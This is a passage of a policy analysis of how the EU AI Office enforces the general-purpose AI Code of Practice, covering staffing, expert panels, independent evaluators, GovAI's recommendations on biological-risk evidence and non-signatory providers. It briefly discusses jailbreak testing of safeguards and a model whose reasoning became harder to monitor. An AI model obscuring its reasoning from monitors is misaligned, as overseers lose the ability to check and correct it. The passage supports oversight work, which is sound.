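Stan's figure of 36 staff for the enforcement unit is close to one that Agence Europe reported from Virkkunen, who said that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, Uuk (2026) noted complaints in October about the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

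Thirty-six people at the AI Office can read Model Reports and ask good questions, but they probably cannot repeat many of the tests. Testing one company's safeguards with a serious attack may take months of work by people with rare skills, and several developers now release new versions within weeks of each other. The Office will therefore have to choose a few claims to check in depth, and the best choices are the claims that a release most depends on.

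The AI Office has some help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, appointed for two years, which the European Commission announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority of the panel can issue an alert about a model, which allows the Commission to request information, evaluate the model and request measures. The panel has already contributed questions to the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. But its members are advisers, most of them with academic jobs, and they cannot replace permanent testing staff.

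Mätzler reports that the Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opened tools for complaints and whistleblowers. Whistleblowers could be especially valuable for robustness, because employees may know about a failed test that is missing from the Model Report.

The Office is also trying to improve the evidence that outsiders produce. In July 2026 it proposed scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and on their managerial and financial independence from the provider. Experts from 19 organisations discussed the proposal, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes their response as positive overall, with some questions and concerns. A score would help the Office decide how much weight to give a report that found no universal jailbreak, but it would not make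 the report's results comparable with those of an evaluator who used different attacks.

In November the Office began looking for experts on embedded evaluations through the European Commission's *Call for participants*. The term usually refers to evaluators who work inside the company, where they could see failed tests, discarded drafts and internal disagreements that a finished report leaves out. They might also come to depend on the company's goodwill, so the independence criteria would matter even more for them.

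### Criticism of the evidence, and what providers reply

GovAI's main complaint is that the AI Office cannot easily compare providers' biological risk evaluations because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. One provider might compare its model with an internet search, another with an older model, and a third with an expert. Each could then report a "small" increase in risk but mean something different by it.

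GovAI makes nine recommendations and gives priority to five:

- evaluating trusted access programmes as well as public releases;
- setting up processes for monitoring, escalation and incident reporting after release;
- reporting how well safeguards perform and withstand biological misuse;
- linking each capability threshold to a named response;
- reporting how much models help with biology in a standard format.

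Most of these recommendations would fit within the existing Model Report. The sample argument shows why the standard format would help. If every provider had to state how many attackers it assumes and what share it expects to stop, the AI Office could at least see which providers were making the most optimistic assumptions. Providers cannot carry out all the recommendations alone, because some need new guidance from the Office or a revised Code.

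Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that providers decide for themselves what counts as an adequate justification, and that they present judgements as if they were technical results. She proposes that the Office maintain a public list of the points where providers make such judgements. Providers would have to explain their choice at each point, and the Office could compare providers.

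Her examples, which come from public documents, vary in strength. In some of its capability tests, OpenAI counted GPT-6 Astra's refusals as successes, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. That judgement was cautious, since it makes the model look more dangerous. OpenAI also released Astra although its reasoning had become harder to monitor. This example is more serious because the decision relied on the model being well aligned, which is difficult to show. Measure 7.5 already calls for some disclosure here, but the Code does not specify how much loss of readability in a model's reasoning is too much.

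Martino Lena also points out that Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, although the company committed to embedded outside evaluators a few days later. The Code would require Anthropic to explain its choice of evaluator, or why it had none, but not to choose the institute.

Providers have mostly answered criticism of particular results and said less about comparability. In reply to FAR.AI's comparison, Google DeepMind's Rohin Shah said that jailbreaks differ in severity. OpenAI has said it will not accept any further loss in its ability to monitor its models' reasoning. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity does address comparability, but it covers only hacking and does not measure how often attacks succeed.

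Providers also have a good reason not to publish everything, since a detailed account of what a classifier misses would help attackers. The Code allows them to remove such details from public summaries, but not from what they give the AI Office. Secrecy is therefore a weak defence for giving the Office results it cannot compare.

### How a provider that has not signed makes its case

A provider that has not signed the Code does not have to give the AI Office a Model Report or make six-monthly updates. It still has to meet Article 55, and it can receive a formal request for information at any time. Christoph notes that the Commission has promised to place more trust in signatories, while other providers can expect more requests and will have to give more detailed information. WSGR Data Advisor, the law firm Wilson Sonsini's blog, recommends setting up procedures in advance for answering such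 requests and checking that the answers are accurate.

The safest approach for a provider is to compare its own measures with the Code's, one by one, and explain every difference. GovAI points out that the Code also informs the Commission's assessment of alternative approaches, so the Office is likely to make this comparison anyway. For example, a provider might set a single limit on expected harm instead of using risk tiers. It could reasonably argue that this limit serves the same purpose as Measure 4.1, and does so more precisely.

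Leaving out external evaluation would be harder to defend. Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators, so the provider could claim that its internal tests were enough. The Office could reply that the leading developers accept outside testing and that a company has an interest in finding its own safeguards adequate. The provider would need unusually strong evidence, such as complete test records and full access so that the Office can repeat the attacks.

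A provider that hasn't signed the Code is also freer to argue to the Office that its model is no more dangerous than others already on sale, because it never agreed to Measure 4.2. But Article 55 requires it to mitigate the risks of its own model, and the comparison would not show that it had done so.

For developers of open-weight models, such as Meta and DeepSeek, the two middle figures in the sample argument would both be 100%, so the argument would rest only on the claim that the model gives an attacker little help.
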